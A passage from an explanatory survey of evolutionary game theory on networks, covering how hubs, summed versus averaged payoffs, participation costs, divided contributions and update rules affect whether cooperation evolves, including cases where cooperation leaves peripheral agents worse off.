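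Such networks are unusual. Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, describe a critical ratio below the mean degree as rare. They obtained the same critical ratio of 3/2 by linking the hubs in a ring, so the hubs do not all have to be linked to each other. They also found that two joined stars support cooperation best when they are equal in size. If one has ten times as many leaves as the other, the critical ratio rises from 2.5 to about 4.5.

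Allen and colleagues attribute these successes to strong ties between pairs of agents. They measure the strength of an agent's ties by the probability that a random neighbour, picking one of its own neighbours at random, picks that agent. On large networks where no agent is too dominant, the critical ratio is 1 divided by a weighted average of these probabilities. On a regular network, where everyone has k neighbours, the probability is 1/k, so the ratio is k. In a large cluster of stars, a hub almost always picks a leaf, which can only pick the hub back, so the hubs' probability is close to 1. The leaves' probability is close to 0 because each hub has many leaves to pick from. The hubs make up two thirds of the weight in the average, so the ratio is 3/2.

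A network can have strong ties even if every agent has the same number of partners and the same total amount of interaction. Suppose each agent in a large regular network has four neighbours but interacts ten times as much with one of them as with each of the others. The critical ratio is then about 1.6, compared with 4 when all ties are equally strong. It approaches 1 as the strongest tie becomes stronger relative to the others.

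Adjusting the strength of ties can also help cooperation on networks where the number of neighbours varies, so this variation is not always a handicap. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (2019) examines networks in which every agent's ties have the same total strength, however many neighbours it has. One example has a mean degree of 5.6 but an effective degree of only 2.47, and under weak selection the effective degree determines whether cooperation succeeds. The paper also constructs power-law networks with arbitrarily large mean degree that still strongly favour cooperation.

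### How far the results reach

The formula is exact only when selection is very weak, but it remains accurate under somewhat stronger selection. Allen and colleagues simulated networks of 100 agents on which cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%, a reduction that biologists have measured in yeast. They ran each case half a million times, and cooperators began to do better than chance at close to the predicted ratio. Payoffs had far more influence in the simulations of Santos and colleagues. No efficient general method exists for selection of arbitrary strength unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

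The use of averaged payoffs matters at least as much. Maciejewski and colleagues found that averaging alone can eliminate the advantage of uneven networks. Allen and colleagues also derived exact formulas for summed payoffs and for birth-death updating, but their survey of random networks, the island results and the ratios for joined stars all assume averaged payoffs and death-birth updating.

The theory also assumes a single cooperator at the start. In *Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit-to-cost ratios*, Richter (2018) studied populations of up to 14 agents and found that with two or more cooperators, the outcome can depend on where they are, even on regular networks. The results for the star also depend on the game staying the same. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) reports that cooperation can evolve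 on a star if the game changes over time.

Even in theory, the critical ratio does not fully rank networks by how well they support cooperation. McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, compared two uneven networks of 50 agents, using summed payoffs and death-birth updating. With b = 10 and c = 1, selection favoured cooperation on both, but it raised a lone cooperator's chance of taking over more on the network with the higher critical ratio.

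This can happen because the ratio shows where selection begins to favour cooperation, but not how strongly it does beyond that point. Suppose the increase in a cooperator's chance of taking over is proportional to b − 2c on one network and to 3b − 9c on another. Their critical ratios are 2 and 3, so the first network looks better. But with b = 10 and c = 1, the increases are in the proportion 8 to 21, so the second network favours cooperation more. The first is better only when b is less than 3.5 times c.

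## Whether payoffs are summed or averaged

The simulations in which uneven networks help cooperation sum each agent's payoffs, while the exact results of Allen and colleagues mostly average them. On a regular network the choice hardly matters, because averaging divides everyone's payoff by the same number and so only makes copying less sensitive to payoffs. On an uneven network, averaging removes the extra payoff hubs get from playing more games.

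### The reply of 2005

Wu, Xu and Wang answered Santos and Pacheco within weeks, in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* They simulated the prisoner's dilemma on Barabási–Albert networks of 10,000 agents with a mean degree of four, again with R = 1 and P = S = 0. They averaged each agent's payoffs and tried three update rules.

| Update rule | Cooperation on scale-free networks, with averaged payoffs |
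|---|---|
| Agents copy the most successful agent in their neighbourhood | Survives at every T, but at a low level over much of the range |
| Agents pick a random neighbour and may copy it if it earns more | Survives at every T, but nearly vanishes above T = 1.4 |
| Fermi rule, under which agents sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less | Dies out above some value of T, which is lower when there is more noise |

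The second rule is the closest to the original. When Wu and colleagues kept this rule but summed the payoffs, cooperation again dominated at every T.

Averaging payoffs instead of summing them is a clean test of the accounting because it changes only comparisons between agents with unequal degrees. The original rule divides the gap between two agents' totals by the larger of their degrees, so agents with equal degrees copy each other with the same probability either way. In the earlier example of a cooperating hub with five cooperating and five defecting leaves, the hub's total of 5 beats a defecting leaf's 1.5. With averaged payoffs, the hub gets only 0.5 while the leaf still gets 1.5, so the hub may copy the leaf instead of the other way round. Even if nine of the ten leaves cooperated, the hub would average 0.9, still less than the one defector's 1.5.

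Wu and colleagues also ran all three rules with averaged payoffs on a random network where every agent had four neighbours. Overall, cooperation was common at low T and rare or absent at high T, as on the scale-free networks. Averaging therefore removed the advantage of scale-free networks in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not make them clearly worse than regular ones.

Later simulations by Maciejewski and colleagues found that heterogeneity can reduce cooperation, though in milder games than the prisoner's dilemma. They compared scale-free networks with square grids over a wide range of T and S, keeping R = 1 and P = 0. With averaged payoffs, the scale-free networks could have less cooperation than the grids when T was below 1 + S. This condition holds in some snowdrift and stag hunt games but never in a prisoner's dilemma, where T is above 1 and S is below 0.

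### Between the two extremes

Two groups studied what happens when hubs keep part of their extra payoff. Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci (2007), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, divided each agent's total payoff by kᵈ, where k is the agent's degree, so d = 0 gives summed payoffs and d = 1 gives averaged ones. As d rose from 0 to 1, cooperation on scale-free networks fell steadily at every temptation value between 1 and 2.

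Szolnoki, Perc and Danku mixed the two measures in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*. They gave each agent the payoff

α × total + (1 − α) × average

and again found a continuous decline. With α = 1, cooperators dominated at every T. With α = 0, they practically died out above T = 1.2, much as on regular networks.

Szolnoki and colleagues also recorded which agents passed on their strategies. For every value of α they tried above zero, strategies spread mainly from agents with many neighbours to agents with few, and the direction reversed only when payoffs were fully averaged. At small values of α, cooperators still occupied most of the hubs even when defectors had taken over much of the rest of the network.

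Hubs keep a large advantage even when α is small. If one agent has 100 neighbours, another has two, and both earn the same amount per game, the first scores 50 times as much as the second when α = 1 and about ten times as much when α = 0.1. They score the same only when α = 0.

Cooperation nevertheless declines well before α reaches zero. Szolnoki and colleagues found that hubs changed strategy much more often when α was small. Cooperators still occupied the hubs most of the time, but defectors displaced them too often for cooperation to spread far from any one hub. A hub has to keep its strategy for a while before its neighbours adopt it, so a slight payoff advantage is not enough.

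### The star, worked out

Maciejewski and colleagues compared summed and averaged payoffs in the donation game on a star, a hub with N leaves, under the Fermi rule and weak selection. For large N, they found that selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds 3 if payoffs are summed, but never if they are averaged.

Coalescence times, the expected times for which two agents have different strategies, give the same result. Every comparison on a star is between the hub and a leaf, and it matters only if one cooperates and the other defects. A leaf copies the hub N times as often as the hub copies that particular leaf. But if payoffs had no influence, the hub's strategy would take over the population with probability 1/2, and a particular leaf's strategy with probability 1/(2N). The two factors of N cancel, so copying in either direction counts equally. Selection therefore favours cooperation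 if the cooperator in such a pair earns more than the defector, on average over the time that they differ.

On a very large star, the hub and a given leaf have different strategies for 3 units of time, and two given leaves have different strategies for 4. The hub is the cooperator for half of those 3 units, or 1.5.

With summed payoffs, the hub's total is so large that the leaf's payoff hardly matters. There are two effects per leaf:

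- **Cost:** The hub pays c during the 1.5 units when it is the cooperator in the pair.
- **Benefit:** The hub receives b from each other leaf that cooperates. This income helps cooperation to spread if the hub is the cooperator, and helps defection if the hub is the defector. Leaves copy the hub and not each other, so a cooperating leaf is more likely to match the hub. The helpful situation lasts longer by half the difference between 4 and 3, or 0.5 units.

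The cooperator's net advantage is 0.5b − 1.5c, which is positive when b/c > 3.

With averaged payoffs, the leaf's payoff matters as much as the hub's, which adds two terms. A cooperating leaf pays c during the other 1.5 units. A defecting leaf receives b from a cooperating hub for 1.5 units, which counts against cooperation. The net advantage becomes

0.5b − 1.5b − 1.5c − 1.5c = −b − 3c

which is negative for any positive b and c.

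The averaged result doesn't depend on weak selection. If a cooperating hub has a defecting leaf, the hub averages less than b − c, while the leaf earns b. If a defecting hub has a cooperating leaf, the hub averages at least 0, while the leaf earns −c. The defector earns more in every mixed pair, whatever the other leaves do, so stronger selection only puts cooperators at a greater disadvantage.

The formulas of Maciejewski and colleagues also give the critical ratios for smaller stars.

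| Leaves | Summed payoffs | Averaged payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −21 | −2.3 |
| 10 | 7.8 | −2.6 |
| 100 | 3.2 | −3.0 |
| Very many | 3 | −3 |

A hub needs at least six leaves before summed payoffs can favour cooperation at all, and with six the ratio is 119.

### Different games in different positions

Maciejewski and colleagues explain that the difference arises because hubs and leaves play different games when payoffs are averaged. Suppose a star has ten leaves, b = 5 and c = 1. With summed payoffs, a cooperator loses 1 in each interaction and its partner gains 5. With averaged payoffs, a cooperating hub loses only 0.1 per leaf, and each leaf still gains 5. A cooperating leaf loses 1, but the hub's average rises by only 0.5. Everyone on a star except the hub is a leaf, and a leaf's cooperation increases the total payoff only if b/c exceeds the number of leaves.

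They therefore consider summed payoffs the more natural choice for comparing networks, because everyone then plays the same game. With averaged payoffs, a scale-free network and a grid differ in the games agents play as well as in who plays whom, even if the two networks have the same mean degree.

### Where new strategies appear

Whether payoffs are summed or averaged also affects how often mutants arise, if they come from copying errors. In a population of defectors everyone earns zero, so the choice makes no difference. In a population of cooperators on a star, summing makes the hub earn far more than its leaves. The leaves then copy the hub almost every time they compare themselves with it, instead of half the time. More copying produces more errors, so defectors appear up to twice as often among cooperators as cooperators do among defectors.

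Nearly all of these defectors appear on leaves, where they have a poor chance of spreading. With 100 leaves and a selection strength of 0.1, the chance that a new defector appears at the hub is below one in a million. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that, on uneven networks, one must multiply each mutant's fixation probability by how often that mutant arises before comparing them. On the star under weak selection, defectors arise more often but in worse positions, and these two effects cancel out, so the threshold of 3 still holds.

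Where mutants appear can also determine whether cooperation is favoured when payoffs are averaged. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (Chowdhury, 2026) examines small networks under birth-death updating, whose tie strengths can vary. For five agents in a row, some choices of tie strengths favour cooperation if mutants appear at random positions, but only when b/c exceeds 7. No choice of tie strengths favours cooperation if mutants appear among newborn offspring.

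Chowdhury also proved that averaged payoffs can still favour cooperation on uneven networks. On any network of six or more agents with a path that visits every agent once, some set of tie strengths favours cooperation at any b/c above 1. The ties have to be very unequal, so that a few agents rarely change strategy and their neighbours keep copying them.

### How many games between updates

Simulations with summed payoffs usually let every agent play all its neighbours before any agent updates its strategy. Maciejewski and colleagues also ran simulations without this rule. At each step, a random agent either played one game with a random neighbour or compared its payoff with a neighbour's. Each agent accumulated payoffs until it copied a neighbour, and then its total returned to zero.

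When updates were frequent, scale-free networks supported more cooperation than grids. Cooperation peaked at about three updates per game on scale-free networks and at one on grids. When games greatly outnumbered updates, the difference almost disappeared, because inequalities also developed on grids. Some agents played more games by chance, earned more, and became less likely to copy anyone. Their payoffs then kept growing, and they influenced their neighbours much as hubs do.

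This comparison means little at the extremes. If agents almost never play, payoffs have no influence, and if they almost never update, the population stays close to its initial mix of half cooperators and half defectors.

### Could the strength of selection explain the split?

Payoffs strongly influence copying in the simulations of Santos and colleagues, while the exact results mostly assume weak selection. This difference in selection strength could be the real source of the disagreement, especially since averaging can itself weaken selection. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) notes that averaging can shrink the payoff differences between individuals even if the selection parameter stays the same.

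However, the accounting changes the result at both strengths of selection.

| | Summed payoffs | Averaged payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong selection, scale-free networks | Cooperation dominates at every T | No clear advantage over a regular network |
| Weak selection, large star | Selection favours cooperation if b/c > 3 | Selection never favours cooperation |

Weaker selection cannot explain the bottom row, because it would shrink the cooperator's advantage without changing its sign.

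*Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (McAvoy, Allen and Nowak, 2019) independently confirms the threshold of 3. It derives exact weak-selection results for networks where m hubs are linked to everyone and the other agents are linked only to the hubs. When agents compare themselves with one neighbour at a time and cooperators incur a separate cost to benefit each neighbour, the critical ratio approaches 4m − 1 as the number of other agents grows. A star has one hub, so its threshold is 3. The paper also proves that no regular network favours cooperation under this update rule, so the star does better than every regular network even though selection is weak.

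Whether payoffs are summed or averaged also matters under death-birth updating. Two large stars joined at their hubs have a critical ratio of 5/2 with averaged payoffs, but the formula that Allen and colleagues give for summed payoffs yields a ratio that approaches 1 as the number of leaves grows. A large ring has a ratio of 2 in both cases, so the joined stars are worse for cooperation than the ring when payoffs are averaged and better when they are summed. A single star, however, does not favour cooperation under death-birth updating even with summed payoffs.

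In *How selection pressure changes the nature of social dilemmas in structured populations* (2012), Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco found that the strength of selection greatly affects the outcome on networks where agents have similar numbers of neighbours, but matters less on very uneven ones. The assumption of weak selection is also harder to satisfy when payoffs are summed. On a star, for example, selection is weak for everyone only if the selection parameter multiplied by the number of leaves is small. A value that is negligible for a leaf can be large for a hub with 1,000 neighbours.

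The few measurements from people fit neither extreme. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, a 2010 study of how players copy one another, estimated a selection intensity of about 1.2, so payoffs clearly influenced whom people copied. But players also switched strategies spontaneously about a quarter of the time, whereas the exact results on fixation assume that this almost never happens. According to *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025), such switching can matter more than the strength of selection. In a prisoner's dilemma, selection could favour cooperation on the more uneven networks when switching was rare, but it favoured defection when switching was frequent, whether selection was weak or strong.

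### A problem with summed payoffs

Tomassini and colleagues showed that adding the same amount, β, to every payoff in a game changes how strategies spread on uneven networks with summed payoffs, even though it does not change how much better one choice is than another. An agent with k neighbours gains an extra kβ, so hubs gain more than leaves. Under the usual copying rules, the addition makes no difference in well-mixed populations or on regular networks.

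In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks, subtracting 1 from every payoff reduced cooperation. Adding 5 made the outcome unpredictable, with high cooperation in some runs and mass defection in others. A hub with 100 neighbours then receives an extra 500 whatever its strategy, so its neighbours have reason to copy it even if it defects. The original results therefore apply only to the payoff values that Santos and Pacheco used, and in particular require a payoff of zero for mutual defection.

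Averaged payoffs avoid this problem but also remove the advantage of having more partners. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, proposed a third measure. They subtract from each payoff the amount a player can guarantee itself whatever its partner does, and add up the results. In a prisoner's dilemma this amount is P, the payoff for mutual defection, since a defector never gets less. Adding a constant to every payoff changes P by the same amount, so the constant no longer affects the outcome.

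With this measure, Luthi and colleagues still found that uneven degrees increased cooperation, though less than with plain sums over the range of games they studied. When P = 0, as in the donation game and the original simulations, the new measure equals the plain sum. So the advantage of uneven networks doesn't come only from where zero is placed, but it does require agents to judge success by their gains relative to playing safe, added up over all their partners.

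### Which measure fits which case

The choice partly depends on what agents notice about one another. If people copy a neighbour because the neighbour is rich, total earnings are the natural measure. If farmers copy a method because it gives a high yield per field, they are comparing averages. In biology, it depends on whether an animal or microbe with more partners has more offspring. Chowdhury's model assumes that contacts determine where offspring go but do not increase their number.

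Tomassini and colleagues give two reasons for averaging payoffs: someone with many contacts probably interacts less often with each, and maintaining a relationship may have a cost. But they find summing more logical on uneven networks, because agents there really do differ in how many partners they have. Luthi and colleagues add that people may have many connections because of social skill or opportunity.

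Limited time is a weaker reason for averaging payoffs than it seems. Suppose the hub of a ten-leaf star has time for only one game a day. Each leaf then plays once every ten days, so the leaves' earnings fall by the same factor as the hub's. If everyone cooperates, the hub still earns ten times as much as a leaf. Averaging would be justified if the leaves filled the rest of their time with other partners, but then the network would no longer be a star.

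Limited time can still narrow the gap between hubs and leaves. Maciejewski and colleagues considered networks where each agent starts the same number of games with random neighbours and also plays in games that its neighbours start. If neighbours' degrees are uncorrelated and the mean degree is four, an agent with 100 neighbours plays about 26 games for each one it starts, and an agent with two neighbours plays about 1.5. The first agent has 50 times as many neighbours but plays only about 17 times as many games. Many real cases probably lie in this middle range, where simulations suggest that uneven networks keep some but not all of their advantage.

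## What a well-connected cooperator pays and provides

Tomassini and colleagues defended averaging payoffs partly by arguing that relationships are costly to maintain. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda (2007) instead summed each agent's payoffs and subtracted a fixed cost h for every game, whether the agent cooperated or defected.

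### A charge for every contact

Let Gᵢ be what agent i earns from all its games before the charge, and kᵢ its number of neighbours. With summed payoffs, agents i and j differ by

(Gᵢ − hkᵢ) − (Gⱼ − hkⱼ) = (Gᵢ − Gⱼ) − h(kᵢ − kⱼ)

and with averaged payoffs they differ by

(Gᵢ/kᵢ − h) − (Gⱼ/kⱼ − h) = Gᵢ/kᵢ − Gⱼ/kⱼ

The charge cancels when payoffs are averaged. When they are summed, it puts the agent with more neighbours at a disadvantage, and it cancels only if both agents have the same number of neighbours, as on a regular network.

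Even a modest charge per link can eliminate a hub's lead. At T = 1.5, the cooperating hub from the earlier example, with five cooperating and five defecting leaves, earns 5 − 10h, while a defecting leaf earns 1.5 − h. The hub stays ahead only while h is below about 0.39.

Masuda simulated 5,000 agents with eight neighbours on average, using the copying rule of Santos and colleagues and payoffs of R = 1 and P = S = 0 before the charge. Masuda compared this network with a random one where every agent had exactly eight neighbours.

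| Charge per game (h) | Where scale-free networks had more cooperation |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | Over a wide range of T, as without a charge |
| 0.3 | Only for T between 1 and 1.4 |
| 0.6 | Only for T between 1 and 1.1 |
| 1 | Nowhere |

Once h reached 0.24, agents with many neighbours earned less than agents with few and changed strategy more often. Strategies then spread from leaves to hubs instead of the other way round. An h of 0.24 means giving up about a quarter of what each partner gains from mutual cooperation, which is not an excessive amount for keeping up a relationship.

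Above h = 2, about half the agents in scale-free networks cooperated whatever the value of T, the same share as at the start. Leaves lost the least, so they had little reason to copy anyone, and some kept their initial strategies for more than 300,000 generations. The scale-free networks seemed to do better again, but Masuda expected this advantage to disappear eventually.

When links reduce payoffs this much, everyone would be better off with no partners, and in a model with changeable links, agents would cut them. The result therefore fits situations that people cannot leave. Masuda's examples are environmental problems and political conflicts, where even the best available outcome may be bad.

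### Is it harmless to shift the payoffs?

Tomassini and colleagues subtracted a constant, h, from every payoff in each game they simulated. Maciejewski and colleagues held that all payoffs can be shifted by a constant without loss of generality. This is true when each player's payoffs are averaged, but false when they are summed in simulations of the kind they ran on scale-free networks, since Masuda obtained different outcomes by changing only h. Two numbers are enough to describe a two-strategy game on a regular network, but an uneven network requires a third to fix the zero point of the payoffs.

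The claim does hold for their threshold of 3 on the star. Under weak selection, the effects of all payoffs add up. In the general formula of McAvoy and colleagues, each position is equally likely to hold a cooperator or a defector, averaged over the time when both strategies are present. A charge that doesn't depend on strategy therefore harms cooperators and defectors equally, and the critical ratio stays the same on any network.

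The participation cost matters only when payoffs strongly influence whom players copy. A hub's payoff then determines whether its neighbours copy it, so a cost that leaves hubs with low payoffs stops them from spreading cooperation.

It also matters whether the constant stands for something players actually give up. Luthi and colleagues proposed subtracting the payoff that a player can guarantee itself, which would cancel Masuda's constant completely. This is sensible if the zero point of the payoff scale is arbitrary. But if the constant stands for hours spent on each relationship, an agent with 100 contacts spends 100 times as many hours as an agent with one, and a measure that removes the constant leaves out something that affects the agent's success.

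### One cost per game, or one per cooperator

Cooperators incur the cost of cooperating, c, in addition to the participation cost that everyone incurs. In the models so far, a cooperator has incurred c once for each partner. Santos, Santos and Pacheco asked in 2008 what happens if each cooperator instead divides a single amount c among all its games.

Three studies used the public goods game. If cooperators contribute c to each game they play, a hub with 99 neighbours spends 100c and a leaf with two neighbours spends 3c. If each cooperator instead divides a single contribution c among its games, both spend c, and the hub puts only c/100 into each pot. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action in Structured Populations* (Santos 2012), one of the three, gave detailed results for 1,000 agents with four neighbours on average.

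| Population | Multiplication factor r at which cooperators begin to survive |
|---|---|
| Well-mixed, in groups of five | 5 |
| Regular network, either kind of cost | About 3.5 |
| Scale-free network, c paid in every game | About 2.5 |
| Scale-free network, c divided among all games | About 1.25 |

Perc and colleagues put the last figure slightly higher, at 1.5. Both values are very low. The smallest group on these networks has three members, so at r = 1.25 a contributor gets back at most 42% of what it puts in. Cooperators survive even though withholding earns more in every group.

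Dividing the cost makes no difference on a regular network, where everyone divides it by the same number, but on a scale-free network it reduces what hubs contribute to each group. Within one group, a cooperator earns less than a defector by the amount it contributed, so a hub that contributes c/100 earns almost as much from that group as the defectors in it.

The number of games each agent plays also matters. When Marta Santos let each agent play only in the group centred on itself, with cooperators contributing c, scale-free networks lost their advantage despite their differences in group size, and cooperation began at about r = 3.5 on every network. With a divided cost, cooperation began at about r = 2 if agents played only in their own groups, and at about 1.5 if they played only in their neighbours' groups.

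In these models a hub's own group contains all its neighbours, which is unrealistic for many collaborations. A scientist with 100 co-authors usually wrote many papers in small teams, not one paper with all of them. Perc and colleagues review simulations that represent groups separately from contacts. In those simulations, the arrangement of groups mattered more than the degree distribution, and much of the benefit of scale-free networks disappeared.

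### Why a divided cost favours hubs

Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009), in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, made the same comparison in a two-player public goods game with multiplication factor F, which is a prisoner's dilemma when F is between 1 and 2.

Suppose F = 1.5 and c = 1. A cooperating hub has k leaves, x of which cooperate, and each leaf has one other neighbour, who defects. If cooperators pay in every game, the hub earns 0.75(k + x) − k and a defecting leaf earns 0.75. If they divide one contribution, each cooperating leaf puts 0.5 into its game with the hub. The hub then earns 0.75(1 + 0.5x) − 1, and a defecting leaf earns only 0.75/k. The hub can convert its defecting leaves when it earns more than they do, which takes the following number of cooperating leaves:

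| Size of hub | Paying c in every game | Dividing c among all games |
|---|---|---|
| 10 leaves | 5 | 1 |
| 100 leaves | 35 | 1 |

A hub that makes a separate contribution to each partner needs more support the more partners it has. If it instead divides one contribution among them, having more partners does not increase the support it needs, and its defecting neighbours gain almost nothing from exploiting it.

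In simulations of 1,000 agents with four neighbours each on average, defectors took over regular networks at every F between 1 and 2. Scale-free networks sustained cooperation when cooperators paid the full cost in every game, and much more of it when they divided the cost among their games. The gain was moderate on networks whose degrees varied less. Dividing the cost also protected cooperation in denser networks. At F = 1.8, cooperation on scale-free networks hardly survived above an average of ten neighbours when cooperators paid in every game, but it lasted up to about 40 when they divided the cost.

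Pacheco and colleagues also calculated whether cooperators tend to increase or decrease from each starting share. On scale-free networks with a cost per game, they found the same kind of coordination game as Pinheiro and colleagues, in which cooperators must exceed a threshold share to increase. With a divided cost, this threshold fell below 0.4% at F = 1.5, or two agents in a population of 500. They assumed that every cooperator already had at least one cooperating neighbour, so the result does not apply to a lone cooperator.

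These results depend on agents copying the decision to give, not the amount. Pacheco and colleagues compare this to a celebrity's donation, which may be small relative to the celebrity's wealth but still prompts many others to donate. A leaf that imitates a hub starts giving c/2 to each partner, although the hub gives each partner far less. In *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (2023), agents also copy the size of the contribution, and unequal contributions could hinder cooperation, at least for some parameter values. That model draws contributions from a given distribution, independent of degree, so it doesn't directly test the 2009 result. But it suggests that cooperation depends on what agents imitate as well as on how much they contribute.

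### The same question under weak selection

Dividing the contribution changes two things at once. The cooperator pays less per partner, and each partner also receives less. Li and colleagues studied this case under death-birth updating and weak selection. A cooperator with k neighbours either pays c and provides b for each of them, or pays c once and provides b/k to each. By their approximation, selection favours cooperation when

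- **cost per game:** b/c exceeds the mean degree;
- **one cost per cooperator:** b/c exceeds the harmonic mean of the degrees, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/k.

If half the agents have two neighbours and half have six, the mean degree is 4. The average of 1/k is ½(1/2 + 1/6) = 1/3, so the harmonic mean is 3. On a regular network with four neighbours each, the threshold is 4 for both kinds of cost. Uneven degrees therefore lower the threshold by a quarter when each cooperator pays once, and leave it unchanged under the other kind of cost. The harmonic mean is below the ordinary mean whenever degrees differ, so by this rule unevenness always helps cooperation when each cooperator pays once.

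The rule agreed well with simulations on small-world, random and scale-free networks, but it can fail badly on extreme networks. McAvoy and colleagues show that death-birth updating never favours cooperation on a star, however cooperators' costs are assigned. The rule predicts that almost any productive cooperation should succeed on a star with 100 leaves, because its harmonic mean degree is about 1.01.

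Li and colleagues also found that selection weakens as degrees become more unequal. With the mean degree and the influence of payoffs held fixed, a cooperator's chance of taking over moves closer to its value without selection. An uneven network can therefore have a lower threshold than an even one and still help cooperators less when b/c is well above it. Cooperators are also less disadvantaged when b/c is below the threshold.

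### Three kinds of good

McAvoy and colleagues separated the cost from the benefit by comparing three kinds of good. For a cooperator with k neighbours, they differ as follows:

| Kind of good | Total cost | Benefit to each neighbour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate favours | kc | b | Giving each person in need as much as possible |
| Divided good | c | b/k | Splitting one fixed donation among them |
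| Shared good | c | b | Looking after a park, or writing free software |

Under weak selection, giving a whole good to one random neighbour has the same effect as dividing it among all neighbours. A model with a divided good therefore also applies to someone who has time to help only one contact a day.

If everyone has four neighbours, the three goods are the same game with b or c multiplied by four. Under the Fermi rule, also called pairwise comparison, cooperation can evolve for each good on some heterogeneous networks, but not for any of them on the homogeneous networks that the paper treats.

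Whether a large enough benefit would allow cooperation to evolve depends only on how benefits are distributed, because costs change the size of the critical ratio but not its sign. So if separate favours have a negative critical ratio on some network, having cooperators bear one cost in total instead of one per neighbour won't help as long as each neighbour still receives the full b. Dividing the benefit among neighbours can help. On random networks of 100 agents under pairwise comparison, divided goods could evolve over a range of densities where separate favours could not.

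### The rich club

McAvoy and colleagues use the name "rich club" for their networks with a few hubs linked to everyone. Suppose one has six central members and 1,000 peripheral ones, who are linked only to the centre. Each central member then has 1,005 neighbours and each peripheral member has six. The weak-selection formulas of McAvoy and colleagues give these critical ratios:

| Kind of good | Pairwise comparison | Death-birth |
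|---|---|---|
| Separate favours | 24 | Negative |
| Divided good | 0.28 | 55 |
| Shared good | 0.05 | Negative |

Under pairwise comparison, nearly every contest is between a central and a peripheral member. Peripheral members tend to copy the central one, so a central cooperator has more cooperators around it than a central defector does. With 1,000 peripheral members, even a slight surplus of cooperators adds a lot to its income. As the periphery grows, the critical ratio approaches 23 if the central member pays for every neighbour, because its costs grow as fast as its income, but approaches zero if it pays only once. For a divided good, the ratio is roughly 276 divided by the number of peripheral members.

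Death-birth updating makes the central members compete mostly with one another, because a peripheral member revising its strategy chooses among the six of them. All six receive the same income from the periphery, but a cooperator bears a cost that its defecting rivals avoid. With separate favours or a shared good, it also gives each rival the full b. With a divided good, each rival gets only b/1,005, and cooperation can then make up the loss in the rarer contests where a central member revises its strategy and chooses between central and peripheral neighbours.

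A critical ratio below 1 means that selection can favour cooperation even when it costs more than it provides. With a divided good, if everyone cooperates, the payoffs are

central member: −c + (5/1,005)b + (1,000/6)b

peripheral member: −c + (6/1,005)b

With c = 1, this gives:

| b | Each central member | Each peripheral member | Whole population | Update rules that favour cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
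| 0.5 | 82 | −0.997 | −503 | Pairwise comparison |
| 2 | 332 | −0.99 | 1,006 | Pairwise comparison |
| 60 | 9,999 | −0.64 | 59,354 | Both |

If nobody cooperated, everyone would get zero. At b = 0.5, cooperation lowers the population's total payoff, and six people gain while the 1,000 peripheral members lose. At b = 60, the total payoff is much higher than zero, but the peripheral members still lose. They gain only when b exceeds 167.5.

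Separate favours can evolve only if b is greater than c, so everyone gains from universal cooperation whenever they evolve, although a central member gains about 167 times as much as a peripheral one. Shared goods are an intermediate case, in which each peripheral member receives 6b and so loses only if b is less than a sixth of c.

### How cooperation spreads among people who lose by it

Peripheral members adopt a harmful strategy because they copy successful neighbours regardless of where the success comes from. On a star with 499 leaves, b = 0.1 and c = 1, a single cooperating leaf earns −1, so its payoff gives the hub no reason to copy it. The hub may still do so by chance, and a few other leaves may then copy the hub. Once 11 leaves cooperate, a cooperating hub earns more than anyone else, and the remaining leaves tend to copy its strategy even though they cannot copy its position.

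The reverse change is harder. If everyone cooperates and one leaf starts to defect, the hub still earns nearly 49 and is very unlikely to copy that leaf. McAvoy and colleagues calculated that with rare mutations and the most favourable selection strength, everyone cooperates about 64% of the time, with the hub earning 48.9 and each leaf about −1. This harmful cooperation therefore doesn't require weak selection.

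Real networks, though less extreme than stars, can produce the same kind of loss. McAvoy and colleagues examined a network of 379 scientists linked by co-authorship, using a rule under which agents weigh their own strategy against all their neighbours'. Cooperation with divided goods could evolve once b/c exceeded about 2.6. At that ratio, universal cooperation increased total wealth but left 75 scientists worse off than they would have been under universal defection. b/c had to reach 34 before everyone gained.

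Inequality also arises when all agents cooperate in the public goods game. Marta Santos found that wealth in this case followed a power law on scale-free networks, whether cooperators contributed to each game separately or divided one contribution among their games, while everyone earned the same on regular networks. In a typical run at r = 1.7 with a divided contribution, only hubs reached the richest class, and all the remaining defectors were in the poorest class.

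Cooperation can still be harmful when interactions are repeated. McAvoy and colleagues let agents play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then doing whatever each partner did last. This lowered the critical ratio but did not change the payoffs once everyone cooperates. Reciprocity can therefore allow harmful cooperation to evolve in more cases.

Having hubs give more, the obvious remedy, takes away the advantage that made cooperation spread. If central members of the rich club increase their contributions until every neighbour gets back what it put in, a divided good becomes something like separate favours, and cooperation of that kind is much harder to establish. Perc and colleagues likewise report simulations of the public goods game in which cooperation fell sharply when contributions rose with degree, and was higher when agents with few connections gave the most.

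One compromise is for each cooperator to put a fraction θ of the benefit it produces into a common pool that the whole population shares equally. This multiplies the critical ratio by 1/(1 − θ). On a star of 100 agents with b = 2 and c = 1, the leaves begin to gain from universal cooperation when θ reaches about one half, which doubles the critical ratio.

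## How agents revise their strategies

In the rich club, where a few central members are neighbours of everyone, selection can favour a shared good under pairwise comparison but never under death-birth updating, even with the same network and payoffs. The update rule matters so much because it determines which positions carry influence, even when agents play no game.

### Three agents in a row

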